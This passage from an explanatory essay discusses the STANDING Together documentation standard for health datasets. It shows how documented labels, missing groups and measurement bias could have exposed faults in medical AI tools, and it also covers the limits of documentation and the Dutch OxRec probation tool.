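The best objection is that such records can endanger people. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, give the example of sexual orientation, which if recorded could expose a patient to prison or even execution in some countries. Where the risk is serious, they recommend publishing totals instead of individual entries. Totals protect patients and show whether a group is missing, but they can't be used to calculate the group's error rate.

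Crude categories also make it hard to tell who is getting poor predictions. In the intensive-care data, the group with the highest error rate was "Other", which made up 15% of patients.

### What documentation standards ask for

The article by Alderman and colleagues sets out the STANDING Together recommendations, a standard for health data that more than 350 people from 58 countries helped to develop. Eighteen of its 29 items cover what the builders of a data set should document, and the other 11 are for its users. Several of the items would have prompted people to ask the right question about faults in earlier cases.

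| Fault | What the recommendations ask for |
|---|---|
| Cost stood in for illness | Who chose the labels, how they produced them, and which labels are proxies |
| Skin images came mostly from White patients | Which groups are missing, and why |
| Pneumonia records had a zero for 91% of patients' heart rates | How much data is missing, and how the curators filled the gaps |
| X-ray models may infer race | Whether developers used such attributes, openly or implicitly |

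Under the recommendations, curators should also report where measurements are less accurate for some groups. Pulse oximeters, for instance, overestimate the blood oxygen of people with darker skin, so a data set can contain a reading for everyone and still misrepresent some of them. Under the same recommendations, users should identify the groups at risk before they start and justify why their data suit the population the tool will serve.

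Documentation does not repair a data set. A developer could disclose that a model uses cost as a proxy for illness and still sell it. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or funder adopts it, and Alderman and colleagues intend it to prompt inquiry rather than serve as a checklist.

Written procedures can also omit important decisions. Paullada and colleagues describe how other researchers tried to rebuild the ImageNet picture collection by following its documented method. The new collection differed from the original, mainly because of how the researchers combined several people's labels for each picture. Documentation also helps only if people read it. Many papers on fairness have tested their methods by comparing men with women in a set of German credit records, although the available documentation shows that sex can't be reliably determined from those records.

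Indirect evidence suggests that practice still lags behind the standards. Alderman and colleagues cite several reviews which found that health data sets record demographic attributes too poorly for anyone to judge which groups they represent. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, a review of tools for kidney tumours, reports that most studies train and test on patients from one hospital, and that performance often drops at another. Some specialties are writing their own rules. The orthopaedic guideline *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* requires authors to discuss small subgroups and populations on which a model might fail, though the requirement alone doesn't show that they comply.

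Outside medicine, the clearest recent evidence comes from the Dutch inspection of OxRec. A proper record of how the probation services had redefined the tool's inputs would have made the mismatch with the Swedish formula obvious, but someone would still have had to collect Dutch data and refit the formula.
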